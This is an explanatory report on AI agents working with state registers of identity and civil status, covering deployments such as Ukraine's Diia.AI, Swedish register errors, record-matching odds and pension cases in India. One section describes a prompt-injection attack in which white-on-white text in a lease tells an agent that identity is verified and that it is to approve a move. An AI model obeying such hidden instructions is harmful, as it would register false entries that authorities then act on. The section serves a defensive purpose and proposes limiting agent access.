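# AI agents and state registers of identity and civil status

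## What a state register is and what AI agents do with it

A state register of persons is an official database that a government keeps under law to record people's dates and places of birth, parents, marriages, deaths, citizenship and addresses. Schools, tax offices, courts and banks rarely investigate these facts themselves and instead rely on the register or a document issued from it. Since 2025, governments have begun to connect AI agents to these registers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling other software, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies in text. So far, agents look up entries and issue documents from them. Governments could also let them change entries, which raises the question of what an agent must and must not do at each stage in the life of an entry, from the evidence behind it to its correction.

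Agents have done this work for little more than a year, so most of the evidence about what goes wrong in registers comes from older systems that relied on human clerks, fixed software rules or statistical models.

### The parts of the system, and one birth

A civil register records vital events, chiefly births, deaths, marriages and divorces. *United Nations Strategy for Legal Identity for All* (Mrkić, 2019), a draft for a UN expert group, defines civil registration as the continuous, permanent, compulsory and universal recording of such events. A person's civil status is their legal situation regarding birth, death, parentage, marriage, name, sex and nationality, and it builds up from these events.

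A population register keeps one current record for each resident, which officials update whenever someone reports a birth, death, marriage or move. A clerk can learn from a civil register that two people married on a certain day in 1998, and from a population register that both are still alive, still married and living in Uppsala. Mrkić does not call a database a population register unless it is linked to the registration of vital events, since that link keeps it current.

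Many states also give each person an identity number at birth and retire it only after death. The number lets one authority find a person in another's files without relying on names, which people share, misspell and change. This is also a risk, because anyone with enough access can use the number to link a person's records across every database that contains it.

Certificates and digital identities let people use this information outside the register. A certificate is a document attesting that an event took place. According to the *Dictionary for Civil Registration and Identification* (Harbitz and Kentala, 2015), a copy of a record issued by a registrar has the full force and effect of the original. A digital identity is an electronic credential, often on a phone, that people use to prove online that they are the person in a given record.

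A birth in Sweden shows how the parts depend on one another. According to the Swedish Tax Agency's *New parents*, a midwife at the hospital normally notifies the agency, which keeps the country's population register. *Birth Report Service API Documentation*, from Inera, a company that Sweden's regions and municipalities own, describes the electronic notice. The hospital's software must send the name of the person reporting, the mother's identity number or date of birth, the child's date of birth and sex, the municipality, whether the child was alive at birth, and the birth order if there were twins. Details of the father are optional. No AI agent is involved in this exchange. Fixed rules check the message, and if it passes, the reply contains the child's new identity number. If it fails, for instance because it is not a new notice, clerks process the case manually.

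The number consists of the date of birth and four more digits, the last of which is a check digit. Inera's documentation uses the example 19960628-2391. The check digit calculation leaves out the century and multiplies the next nine digits alternately by 2 and 1. The digits of the results add up to 49, so the check digit must be 1 to bring the total to a multiple of ten. This catches any single mistyped digit, but not a valid number entered in the wrong person's form.

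The Tax Agency then posts the parent who gave birth an extract from the register, showing everything it has recorded about the child, and a form for the name, which the parents must register within three months. The extract and the number help the family obtain other documents and services. Harbitz and Kentala use the term "breeder document" for a document that a person uses to obtain a more valuable one, and they rank the birth certificate as the most important of these. In Sweden the number serves much of that purpose. It gives the child access to the welfare system, according to the Swedish Refugee Law Center's *Civil registration* (2025). Parents abroad need it before they can apply for the child's passport, according to Sweden Abroad, the website of the country's embassies.

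When the parents are not married, the other parent has 14 days to confirm parenthood online. The Swedish Tax Agency's *Notify us that you have become a parent* describes the steps: log in with a personal identity number, declare parenthood and sign with an electronic identification. The child must already be in the register. The midwife's notice produces the child's own identity number, which the child will later use to log in. A father, for example, proves his identity with a credential based on his own register entry and uses it to add an entry about his daughter.

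Each step relies on the one before it, so if the first never happens, the later ones have no basis. Mrkić cites estimates that about one billion people lack proof of legal identity and that some fifty million newborns a year go unregistered.

### Why other authorities act on an entry

Under section 6 of Estonia's Population Register Act, published in the state gazette Riigi Teataja, data in the register are presumed correct and public duties are performed on the basis of them, with exceptions for certain data. This makes it an authoritative register, meaning that other authorities must treat its content as true or do so by default. According to the Estonian Ministry of the Interior, where a law refers to the use of register information, the proceedings that follow are based on that information.

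Authorities rely on a shared register for a practical reason. If each gathered its own evidence, a woman could be recorded as married at the tax office and single at the pension office, and she would have to prove her marriage again at each office. But errors in the register are also presumed correct. That presumption can in principle be overturned by proof, but somebody first has to notice the error and produce the proof, usually the person the entry describes.

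Entries also differ in legal effect. An evidential entry records a legal situation that already exists. According to CIEC, the International Commission on Civil Status, a couple who wed in church in Estonia are married from the moment both have answered yes to an authorised clergyman, and the civil authority only transfers the data to the register. The couple are still married if a clerk forgets to do this. Similarly, a district court in Sweden decides on an adoption and, once the decision is final, informs the Tax Agency, which records it.

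A constitutive entry creates the legal situation. When unmarried Swedish parents notify the Tax Agency that they want joint custody, joint custody applies from the date on which the agency registers it; until then the parent who gave birth has sole custody. Similarly, an Estonian resident with several permanent homes must report them all and, according to the City of Tartu's *Residential address*, select one as the address "with legal effect". The choice in the register makes that home the legal address, regardless of any difference between the buildings.

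The two kinds of entry can look identical on a screen. Swedish parents can also obtain joint custody by an agreement, valid from the day the municipal Social Welfare Board approves it, or by a court judgment, which generally applies once it comes into force. Three children's records may all read "joint custody" even though the entry itself created the custody in only one of them. An agent or a clerk who sees only those words cannot tell how a mistaken entry would affect the family's legal position.

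### Agents and four levels of access

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which developers connect to a list of functions, such as looking up a record, producing an extract or sending an email. The model reads the user's message, selects a function and fills in the details. Other software runs the function and returns the result, and the model then selects the next step or replies. In his RBC-Ukraine column *Епоха AI-агентів* (2026), Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, contrasts this with classical algorithms that follow a rigid script. The Swedish birth service follows such a script and should always apply the same rule to the same message, which an agent is not guaranteed to do. The Swedish Tax Agency uses machine learning, but that does not by itself make its systems agents.

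What an agent can do to a register depends more on which functions its developers connect than on how capable the model is. These actions fall into four levels.

1. Answering questions. The agent explains rules and procedures and has no access to anybody's record. A wrong answer may cost someone a deadline, but the entry stays as it was.
2. Reading entries and issuing extracts. The agent looks up a record and produces an official document from it. It can open the wrong person's record, or give the right one to the wrong person, and the resulting document carries legal weight.
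3. Preparing a proposed entry. The agent drafts a change, such as a new address, which has no effect until someone or something else accepts it. How much protection this gives depends on whether whoever accepts it really checks.
4. Write access. The agent has the technical power to change an entry directly, and other authorities may act on the change before any human being has looked at it.

The level determines what an agent can do, but not on whose behalf it acts. That question arises with Estonia's identity numbers for agents.

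### Diia.AI and other current deployments

The best-documented deployment is in Ukraine, where the state offers public services through a portal and mobile app called Diia. On 1 September 2025, the government presented Diia.AI, a chat assistant on the portal. The minister responsible said it would help people find services and check data in state registers (President of Ukraine, *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects*, 2025). At launch, it could complete one service, the income certificate.

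A user logs in to the portal, opens the chat and types a request such as "I need an income certificate". A filter screens the message for harmful or suspicious content. The language model, a version of Google's Gemini, interprets the request and matches it to a service. The agent then fills in the data itself and sends the finished document to the user's account and email address, according to *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. The entry *Diia.AI* (2026) in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies adds that part of the processing runs in the cloud, while register data stay isolated from it. This isolation protects privacy but doesn't make the data more accurate. The entry also warns that responses may vary with the wording and context of a request.

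Diia.AI went beyond income certificates and came closer to civil status on 14 May 2026, when the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine added the agent to the mobile app with three services: residence extracts for adults, residence extracts for children, and payment of traffic fines (*Diia.AI on mobile*, 2026). A parent can select one child or all of them and download the extracts in the chat. The agent sends notices of fines with a payment link, without being asked. The ministry released the app version as an open beta, or public test.

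By March 2026, before the app version existed, more than 200,000 people had used Diia.AI and had obtained over 6,000 certificates through it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). At most about 3 per cent of users had therefore obtained a certificate, and most were using the assistant for information and advice. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) cites a ministry figure of 3 million users for the app version's first month but gives no breakdown by service, so it is unclear how many residence extracts were issued.

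All of this belongs to the first two levels, and so does a South Korean pilot that Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, launched with the interior ministry in March 2026 (Kakao, 2026). A user types a request for a resident registration certificate. The agent explains who is eligible, takes the user through authentication and gets the digital document issued. Users can get more than 100 types of certificate this way.

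The third level is starting to appear, mainly for benefits. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) reports that South Korea plans a public agent whose tasks range from issuing certificates to welfare applications. Applying for a benefit is still different from proposing an entry in a civil register, though the technical step from one to the other is short. In Ukraine, the ministry also wants Diia to suggest programmes to people unasked, based on what the registers already hold about them, such as student status. InternetUA's *Дія почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first such service. A student whose status is missing from the register would presumably get no offer, and might never learn that one was available.

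Elsewhere, agents mostly help officials with office work. Singapore's government is testing tools for coding, report writing and scheduling. *Singapore to create registry for AI agents* (Marketing-Interactive, 2026) describes the safeguards in development, including a list of agents and their owners and restrictions on actions such as deleting files. Kyslyi's column gives examples from Singapore, Japan, Britain, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, none of which involves changing anyone's civil status.

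No documented case is known of a state letting an AI agent change civil status entries, though one may exist, since a pilot in a single register office could easily go unnoticed. Even in Ukraine, where people can already marry by video call through Diia (24 Канал, *Дія стає ближчою*, 2026), marriage is not among the services the ministry has announced for its agent.

### When the record is wrong

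Suppose a mother asks Diia.AI for her daughter's residence extract, but the register still has the family's old address. The agent interprets the request correctly, finds the right child, copies the entry accurately and delivers the document within minutes. It has followed all of the mother's and the ministry's instructions, but the school may still turn the girl away because the extract shows an address outside its district. Diia has a separate service, which doesn't use AI, for correcting such errors. 112.ua's *The 'Diia' app now allows correcting errors in residence data* recommends it to people who found errors in an extract they ordered, and to those whose digital passport has no address or the wrong registration date.

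An alignment requirement is a condition that an agent must meet for its actions to serve the law and the people in the register, even when its evidence or instructions are wrong. Producing the right document for the right request is part of this, but it is not enough, since the mother in the example did receive the right document.

The old address may be the fault of whoever keeps the register, and an agent that quietly changed it could do more harm than one that copied it. The agent has only a conversation to go on, so it would be replacing an entry that someone can trace and contest with its own guess. It can still show the date of the entry, ask the mother whether the address is right before it issues anything, direct her to the correction service, or pass the discrepancy to a clerk. None of these needs write access. However, if the agent queried every extract, people would soon confirm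 without reading.

An agent's instructions can be wrong, just as records can. If the Swedish Tax Agency let an agent handle custody notifications, a father could falsely tell it that the mother had agreed to joint custody. If the agent could only propose an entry, a clerk might notice that the mother's signature was missing. With write access, the agent could complete the registration on the father's word alone. Joint custody registered this way applies from the date of registration, so schools and clinics would have good reason to treat him as a custodian from that day.

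## How wrong entries get into a register

Lies such as the father's cause only some of the errors in a register. In Sweden, the most common reason for a wrong address is an unreported move, according to *Nationell lägesbild över befolkningen* (2026). In this yearly report, the Swedish Tax Agency (Skatteverket) tells the government who lives in the country and how far the population register gets this wrong.

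### Unreported events and false reports

People forget to report a move, put it off or think it doesn't matter, especially if they see the new home as temporary. Someone who leaves for a year and stays for ten may never feel it is time to report the move. When a Swedish resident dies abroad, the family often doesn't tell the agency, and pension payments can continue for years.

Some entries are wrong because people don't know they have to report a change. Skatteverket's previous *Nationell lägesbild över befolkningen* (2025) describes how the agency sent reminders to foreign students whose residence permits had expired. Many then reported that they had left, so the agency could remove them from the register without an investigation. An AI agent could send such reminders without write access to the register. Its ability to read documents would help little here, because an unreported event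 leaves no document to read.

People mostly make false reports for money. Some couples claim to have separated so that they can collect housing benefit or child support. About 33,500 Swedish married couples have different registered addresses, and 4,300 of these have children together and have lived apart on paper for at least a year. Many surely do live apart, so these are only possible cases of fraud. The tax motive is easier to see. Municipal tax depends on where a person was registered on 1 November of the previous year, and 2,169 people since 2016 have reported moving to another municipality and back around that date. They cut their potential income tax by an average of 1.05 percent.

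Some frauds leave the entry correct. Two people who marry only so that one of them can live in Sweden are legally married, and the register rightly shows this. An agent that compared the entry with the marriage certificate would find nothing wrong.

### Clerical slips and rules that no longer fit

About 975 people had their date of birth changed in the Swedish register in 2024. Some had given the wrong date when they moved to Sweden, and for others a caseworker had mistyped it. Caseworkers also sometimes record a married person as unmarried. A similar mistake can lead to a living person being recorded as dead, as still happens in the United States.

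Flat numbers cause trouble on a larger scale. Many buildings have their own numbering, which differs from the municipality's official one, and residents report the number on their door. In other buildings the official numbers are missing altogether, which can leave the register incomplete even if no resident or clerk makes a mistake. In 2025, Skatteverket had 602 people registered at a single property with nothing to show who lived where, because the property was not classed as rental housing for tax purposes.

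The rules are another source of error. Under Sweden's 1991 registration law, a person counts as living at the property where they regularly sleep. This works badly for people who divide their time between two homes or two countries. Skatteverket now describes errors as largely structural and wants the whole law reviewed.

A rule change can also produce errors. Until September 2022, Skatteverket removed people as "missing" only after two years without a known home. It now removes them at once, and since late 2023 it has also applied the rule to people who refuse to say where they live. Removals of this kind rose from 205 in 2022 to 4,635 in 2024. But 963 of the people removed in 2024 applied to re-enter the register later that year, and were back in it after 66 days on average. In the meantime, they risked losing benefits and could have had difficulty getting medical care. Skatteverket concludes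 that they had probably been in Sweden all along. An AI agent that applied the rule correctly would have made the same errors more quickly.

### How many entries are wrong

At the end of 2025, the Swedish register held 10,605,529 people, and Skatteverket estimates that two to three percent were registered wrongly. At least 65,000 people should have been removed because they had moved abroad or died there. Between 96,000 and 154,000 adults were registered at the wrong address. At least 23,500 more people lived in Sweden and should have been in the register but were not.

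These figures add up to between 184,500 and 242,500 people, or 1.7 to 2.3 percent of the registered population, which is slightly below the agency's own range. The total may be lower because two of the figures are minimums and the address figure leaves out children.

The 2026 report mentions only "calculations and random checks" as its basis, but the 2025 edition explains how the agency made that year's estimates. It used two methods:

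- A statistical model estimates the size of each type of error. It relies on data from Statistics Sweden that arrive late, so the agency takes the error rate from the latest year it can measure and assumes that the rate has stayed the same. The groups it counts include commuters with a wrong home address, and people who have earned income in Sweden two years running without being in the register.
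- The agency also checks random samples of adults and scales up the share of errors it finds.

The two methods agreed well on the number of adults with wrong addresses in 2024. The model gave 104,362 and the samples gave 107,001, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 93,706 to 122,000. They disagreed on the number of adults who should have been removed from the register. The model gave 78,272, while the samples gave 105,508, with an interval from 92,311 to 120,569. I therefore treat 65,000 as a lower bound rather than a best estimate.

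Neither method covers civil status. In its annual report for 2025, Skatteverket states that its measure leaves out errors in names and family relationships. The two to three percent concerns only where people live and whether they belong in the register. Nobody can therefore say how many Swedes the register wrongly lists as married or as a child's parent.

The Dutch error rate is of the same order as the Swedish estimates. Digital Government's *2024 Quality Report on System of Base Registries* (2025), a summary on a Dutch government website, reports that 97.4 percent of address registrations in the country's population register match reality, which leaves 2.6 percent that do not. The two countries may count errors differently, so the figures may not be directly comparable.

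The Swedish agency also receives reports of suspected errors from outside. Public authorities must report them, and landlords and private individuals may. In 2025 the agency received 172,614 such notices about 122,675 people, and acted on 28,234 of the notices, or about 16 percent. JO, Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman, notes that the number of notices has more than doubled since 2019 and that the agency can handle only a minority of them. The agency uses fixed automated checks and AI to rank the notices by the harm the error could do, which doesn't require an AI agent. It doesn't tell the authorities and companies that act on its data when it has received a notice, so a school or bank can't tell from the data that an address is disputed.

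### What an agent should infer from silence

Since June 2024, Skatteverket, the Swedish tax agency, has written to some residents when another person reports moving to their address. The letter names the newcomer and asks whether that person lives there. In 2025, the agency wrote to 453,417 people. Of these, 172,508 confirmed the move and 14,520 denied it, so 41 percent answered. If the resident doesn't reply, the agency normally registers the move.

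*Brevrutin stoppar misstänkta folkbokföringsfel*, an article in the Swedish property magazine Fastighetstidningen, reports that most of the suspect registrations stopped in 2024 involved a wrong flat number, so a denial need not mean fraud. However, the article's count of letters is much higher than the agency's.

Among those who answered, 7.8 percent said no. If false or mistaken moves were equally common at the addresses of the 266,389 people who did not answer, about 20,700 more people would have said no had they replied. The true number could be much lower, because people with a stranger at their address have a reason to reply. It could also be higher, because some residents have sold the use of their address and others have left the country.

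Suppose that 5 percent of reported moves are false, and that 59 percent of residents stay silent when the report is true. If only 30 percent stay silent when it is false, silence lowers the probability that the report is false from 5 to 2.6 percent. If 90 percent do, silence raises that probability to 7.4 percent. An agent that doesn't have these rates can't tell whether silence makes a false report more or less likely.

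The letter may also go to the wrong person, because the agency writes to people already registered at an address, who may not include the owner. Centrum för rättvisa (2025), a Swedish public-interest law firm, represents a woman in a claim for damages. She owns a 40-square-metre summer cottage but is registered at her flat, and she says many strangers were registered at the cottage. The agency would ask the earlier strangers about the next one, and the owner would hear nothing. The agency is now developing services that let more people object before it registers a move.

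There are good reasons to let a move stand when the current resident does not reply. Otherwise, anyone with an inattentive flatmate could lose access to services that depend on a correct address. But this rule for handling missing evidence does not make the entry more likely to be correct. An agent should apply the rule, record that the resident did not reply, and never later treat the entry as one the resident confirmed.

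### Why most flags could be wrong

An agency with more suspected errors than its staff can check might ask an agent to search the whole register and flag entries that look wrong. Suppose that 2.5 percent of 10.6 million entries are wrong, and that the agent flags 90 percent of the wrong entries and 5 percent of the correct ones.

The register then has 265,000 wrong entries, of which the detector catches 238,500, and 10,335,000 correct entries, of which it flags 516,750. Only 32 percent of the 755,250 flagged entries are actually wrong. The rest belong to people whose entries are correct, even though the detector flags only 5 percent of correct entries. The result is the same whether the detector is an agent, a statistical model or a fixed rule.

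What matters most is how common errors are among the entries it searches:

| Share of searched entries that are wrong | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 2.5 percent | 32 percent |
| 50 percent | 95 percent |

The same detector is therefore nearly useless for finding a rare error, such as a false identity, across a whole population. It could be very useful for checking people whom a landlord or another authority has already reported, if about half of those reports are right and the detector works equally well on this group.

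A flag that is right a third of the time is still useful, since a flagged entry is about thirteen times as likely to be wrong as an average one. It can justify moving a case up the queue, comparing the entry with another source, or asking the person about it. When the Swedish agency receives an error notice about someone with a digital mailbox, it already sends that person an automatic reminder to report any move.

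A flag should not by itself change an entry, remove a person or stop a payment. Swedish law supports this. The agency may temporarily register someone to a municipality instead of an address while it investigates, but only if the existing address is probably wrong and is causing trouble for someone else there. A 32 percent chance is not "probably" in any ordinary sense of the word.

A flag and an unanswered letter should not be enough either. If the agency wrote to all 755,250 flagged people and 59 percent failed to answer, as in 2025, those who didn't answer would include roughly 300,000 people with correct entries. Investigating every flag would take about four years at the 2025 rate, when the agency closed 190,309 checks on moves within and out of Sweden.

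### Forged documents and hidden instructions

Between 2019 and 2025, Skatteverket removed 418 false identities from the register. In most cases, the person had shown a passport from an EU or EEA country when reporting a move to Sweden. The agency removed 168 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, but it had made a special effort to find false identities in 2024, so the drop doesn't show that forgery has declined.

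Some forgers appear to sell complete packages of false identity papers, an address, and a vehicle or employment contract that gives the buyer a reason to need a Swedish identification number. Caseworkers have noticed striking similarities between documents in supposedly unrelated cases. An agent could help find these similarities because it can compare thousands of files, while a clerk sees only a few. It would need old data as well as current entries. When the agency examined addresses that at least 20 people had used as a contact address, it found that several had been used by three to five times as many people as a search of the current data showed.

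Other schemes use genuine identity papers. Criminals recruit people from other EU countries, supply them with false job and rental documents, and help them register in Sweden. When the recruits leave, the criminals keep using their electronic identification and bank cards. Biometric checks can confirm that the recruit is the person in the passport, but not that he means to stay. A study with authorities from about ten EU countries found this kind of misuse more common in the Nordic countries than in southern Europe and linked the difference to faster, more automated registration. In Riksdagen's *Utökade befogenheter för Skatteverket inom folkbokföringsverksamheten*, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a new offence of helping others to register falsely.

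Besides false facts, as in a forged lease, a document can contain instructions meant for an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives its task and the document as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow. An applicant could add a line to a lease in white letters on a white background, stating that an official has already verified the applicant's identity and that the agent should approve the move. A clerk wouldn't see the line, but the agent might read it and obey. The fixed rules behind the Swedish birth notice don't have this weakness, because they treat whatever arrives in a field as data.

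The success rate of such attacks depends on the model, its defences and the attacker's persistence, so a rate measured on one agent is a poor guide to another. Even at a success rate of one in a hundred, someone who submitted a hundred documents would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, if each attempt were independent. A forger could then put the wording that worked into every package he sold. Skatteverket reports no attack of this kind.

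The safest response is to assume that some hidden instructions will work and to limit what they can do. One component reads the lease and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as a date, an identity number and an address chosen from the official list. A second component, which has no access to the lease, compares the form with the register and prepares a proposed entry, which a clerk or a fixed rule accepts or rejects. A hidden instruction can still make the first component fill in a false address, but that is no worse than an applicant typing one, and the same checks apply. The protection is weaker if the form has a free-text field, because the instruction can reach the second component through it, and is lost if a single agent both reads the lease and can write to the register.

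## Matching a record to the right person

Most register work, such as entering a death, a divorce or a new address, begins with deciding whose record a document concerns. Even when a lease is genuine, for example, someone still has to find the tenant among the 10.6 million people in the Swedish register. If they pick the wrong person, the entry will be false even though the document is genuine, and checking the document again won't reveal the mistake. An agent that only issues extracts also has to pick the right person each time it opens a record.

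### False matches and missed matches

A false match treats records of two different people as records of one person. Suppose a hospital reports that Anna Berg has died, and an agent enters the death for another Anna Berg with the same date of birth. Both women's records are now wrong, so the living woman may lose her pension while the dead woman's pension continues.

A missed match treats records of one person as records of two. If a hospital misspells a dead person's surname and the agent finds no matching record, the death goes unrecorded. If a document concerns a newcomer, the agent may create a second record for someone who already has one.

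People who don't live in Sweden but need to deal with its authorities can get a coordination number instead of a personal identity number. By the end of 2025, Skatteverket had closed 319,658 coordination numbers, for example because the holder had received a personal identity number or already had another coordination number. Only the closures of duplicate coordination numbers suggest that the agency had failed to match someone to an existing record, and it doesn't say how many of those there were.

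A false match is usually harder to undo than a missed match. Once two people's documents are in one record, somebody has to work out which belong to whom, whereas a clerk who finds that one person has two records can join them. But some authorities stop paying people as soon as they find a discrepancy between two databases, so people can lose their income because of a missed match.

### Calculating the odds

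The standard statistical method comes from Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field, such as surname or date of birth:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people change their names and clerks make typing errors.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to different people, which happens by chance.

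Dividing *m* by *u* gives the strength of the evidence when a field agrees. If surnames agree in 95 percent of true matches and in 1 of 500 pairs of strangers, agreement is 475 times as likely when the records belong to the same person. When a field disagrees, the ratio is (1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*), which is normally below 1.

The calculation starts from the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone has compared a field. If the person is somewhere in a register of 10.6 million, the odds that a randomly chosen record is theirs are about 1 to 10.6 million. Multiplying these odds by the ratio for each field gives the odds that the record is the right one. The other figures in this example are invented:

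| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | *m* / *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 1 in 30,000 | 29,400 |
| Rare surname | 0.95 | 1 in 500 | 475 |
| Rare first name | 0.90 | 1 in 200 | 180 |

The three ratios multiply to about 2.5 billion. Dividing that by 10.6 million gives odds of about 237 to 1, so a match on this evidence would be wrong about once in 238 times.

Now suppose that 1 in 50 people share the surname and 1 in 50 share the first name. The ratios for the names fall to 47.5 and 45, and the odds fall to about 6 to 1, so the match would be wrong about one time in seven even though the same three fields agree. On average, 0.14 strangers in a register of this size would share all three details with the person, compared with 0.0035 if the names are rare.

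An agent can also be more confident in a match if it knows that the person is in the register and only one record agrees on all three fields. For the common names, the odds that the match is right then rise from 6 to 1 to about 37 to 1, because a wrong match would require both an error in the right record and a stranger who fits. But if half of the documents concern people who aren't in the register, the odds for a single match are only about 5 to 1. This matters in Sweden, where some residents are missing from the register.

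### Common names and names with several spellings

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent, both among pairs of records from different people and among pairs from the same person. Within either group, agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely.

First names and surnames are often not independent, because a surname that is common in one country tends to go with first names that are common there. Suppose 1 in 50 people in the whole register have a certain first name, but 1 in 10 of those with a certain surname do. Once the surname agrees, a matching first name multiplies the odds that the record belongs to the right person by 9 instead of 45. The true odds are then about 1.2 to 1, while a program that assumes independence reports 6 to 1. Twins are an extreme case, since they share a date of birth and usually a surname, which leaves only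 the first name to tell them apart.

Dates of birth can also mislead, because authorities often record 1 January for people who don't know their exact date. If 1 in 3,000 people share such a date, instead of 1 in 30,000, the odds that a match is correct for someone with common names fall from 6:1 to 0.6:1, so the match is more likely to be wrong than right.

Variable spelling causes the opposite error. A Ukrainian named Shevchenko in her passport may be Sjevtjenko in a Swedish letter. A program that compares the names character by character treats this as a disagreement, and divides the odds that the two records belong to the same person by about 20 instead of multiplying them by 475. For someone with rare names, this changes the odds from 237 to 1 in favour of a match to 40 to 1 against.

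False matches mostly affect people from groups with few surnames or many estimated birth dates, while missed matches mostly affect people who have changed their names or whose names were originally written in another alphabet. A system with a low average error rate can still make frequent errors with these groups.

A looser comparison, which accepts similar spellings, finds more of the missed matches but also accepts more records that belong to other people. Suppose it raises *m* for the rare surname from 0.95 to 0.99 and *u* from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100. The odds when all three fields agree then drop from 237 to 1 to about 49 to 1. That drop may be acceptable if it means finding Ms Shevchenko, but it is harder to justify for someone with a common name, whose odds were only 6 to 1 to begin with.

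### What a language model can and can't add

A language model can recognise that Shevchenko and Sjevtjenko are probably the same name, and it can find a former surname mentioned in a letter. A fixed rule would miss both unless it had been written to catch them. However, two records alone don't show how many other people would fit equally well. If an agent writes that it is 99 percent sure of a match, that figure may have no connection to how often the matching details occur in the register.

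A good score on a matching test can also be misleading. Suppose an agent wrongly matches a document to another person's record in only 1 of every 1,000 such comparisons. In a register of 10.6 million people, about 350 share any given date of birth. If the agent compares each document with all of their records, it will match about one document in three to the wrong person. Yet the same agent would look nearly perfect on a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. A useful test needs a realistic number of other people's records, including those of relatives and people with the same name, and separate results for groups whose names are hard to match.

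Dividing the work would be safer. The agent can read the document and suggest spellings, while a statistical model uses the register's name frequencies to calculate the odds of a match. The agent shouldn't be able to overrule that result just because a letter sounds convincing.

### Identity numbers and stopped pensions in India

Even with identity numbers, someone still has to match each number to the right record when first attaching it. If they choose the wrong record, the error will look like a certain match from then on.

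The Indian state of Haryana links government databases through a Family ID, which gives each family an eight-digit number. According to the Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera, village operators collected each family's details, including their Aadhaar numbers, which India issues on the basis of fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. A central system then used Aadhaar to find the same people in databases of births and deaths, property, tax and electricity use. If neither these data nor a visit established a family's income, the state derived it with what it called "logic-based artificial intelligence". The state hasn't published the method, and nothing suggests that an AI agent was involved.

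The state used the result to decide who could receive a pension. In the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), a written reply, the chief minister said the state had stopped 104,655 pensions between the start of 2022 and 18 February 2023. By then it had restored 67,614, or 65 percent, after checking again. The checks were still going on, so some of the remaining 37,041 may have been stopped wrongly.

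Much of this comes from one district, Yamunanagar, where stopped pensions rose from 2,453 in one financial year to 35,535 in the next. The state restored 32,741 of those 35,535, compared with about half in the rest of Haryana. A fourteenfold jump looks more like a bad batch of data or one faulty step than thousands of separate errors, though the reply gives no cause. Any automated system, with or without an agent, should halt when its output changes this much.

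Some pensioners lost their money because the database listed them as dead. Dhuli Chand, aged 102, had been without his pension for six months when he led a mock wedding procession to meet officials in September 2022, carrying a sign saying he was alive. The Tribune's *Pension predicament* reports a similar case from July 2025, when 73-year-old Mahavir Singh learned that the system listed both him and his wife as dead, although only she had died. The error resembles a false match between husband and wife, but an official blamed Aadhaar details that nobody had updated in the Family ID.

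The chief minister replied that the state had relied on information provided by the beneficiaries. That can't easily explain why living people were recorded as dead, since they are unlikely to have reported their own deaths. A relative or a village operator may have entered the wrong detail, or the system may have attached another person's death to their record. The state didn't tell the Pulitzer Center's reporters whether data entry or the algorithm was at fault, so the Haryana case is strong evidence of harm from linked databases but much weaker evidence about matching itself.

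The evidence on matching is clearer in Rajasthan, a neighbouring state that also linked its pension records to Aadhaar. The Pulitzer Center's *Companies Gain, Elders Lose* (2025) describes pensioners who had problems because two databases gave different names, sexes or dates of birth. After a clerical change, one woman, Gangadevi, was recorded as a man called Ganga Singh. Sangri Devi, aged 81, lost her pension for more than two years after the system listed her as dead. An activist found that her pension record made her nine years younger than her Aadhaar card did. She was eligible at either age, because women qualify from 55. Officials also acknowledged that the wrong Aadhaar number was sometimes entered by hand in villages.

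Rajasthan cancelled about 1.3 million pensions for death or migration in 2023–24, and officials said automated processes had made 95 percent of the decisions about deaths. Many of the cancellations were surely right, since the state has more than nine million pensioners, many of them very old.

### Convictions under another name

Unlike the people in Haryana, a criminal suspect may not want the state to know who they are. In the Netherlands, the Matching Authority decides which identity the criminal justice system should use for a suspect or convicted person. From 2014 to mid-May 2025, it found 867 cases in which the name in a final judgment differed from the identity it later settled on. The figure comes from the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026), a government answer to questions in the Dutch lower house.

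Newspapers have reported far larger numbers, up to 50,000, which the government says it can't confirm. Not all 867 cases left an innocent person with someone else's conviction. About 4 percent were obvious typing errors and 16 percent were changes of name. In 70 percent, the identities differed significantly, but there was no sign of harm to another person. The remaining 10 percent, or about 87 cases, showed signs that a different, real person had suffered. All these shares are provisional, and people may have been harmed in cases that showed no sign of it.

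Errors often begin when a suspect gives a false or incomplete identity that the police can't check at the time. Fingerprints may later point to someone else, but the investigation can take longer than the trial. Prosecutors and courts also don't always use the latest name. The police detained two people at identity checks for crimes that others had committed, and released them once the mistake became clear. Such errors can also let the guilty person escape, as in at least one case where the authorities couldn't carry out the sentence.

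The government describes human decisions and automatic links between databases in this process, but no AI agent. Since early 2026, officials have been able to reverse changes made by the links, but only a court can alter the name in a final judgment. The best match available at arrest may not be the best match at trial, so an agent should record what evidence it used and check the identity again before each serious step.

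### Fingerprints and faces

Biometric comparison can link records to the same person when names and dates can't. Since 2023, Skatteverket has been able to compare a person's face and fingerprints with those stored in their identity document. It had to destroy the data immediately after the check. A Riksdagen committee explains that this check confirms that the document belongs to the person, but can't show that they are already in the register under another name. Someone with two convincing passports could therefore pass it twice.

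Sweden changed this with an amending act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i folkbokföringslagen (1991:481)* (2026), which took effect on 1 December 2026. The agency may now store fingerprints, facial images and the measurements taken from them, and compare a newcomer's data with what it already holds. It may also compare the data of people aged 14 or over with the Swedish Migration Agency's files. These comparisons may not have begun, because the committee noted that the law permits them without requiring them and that the technical systems might start later.

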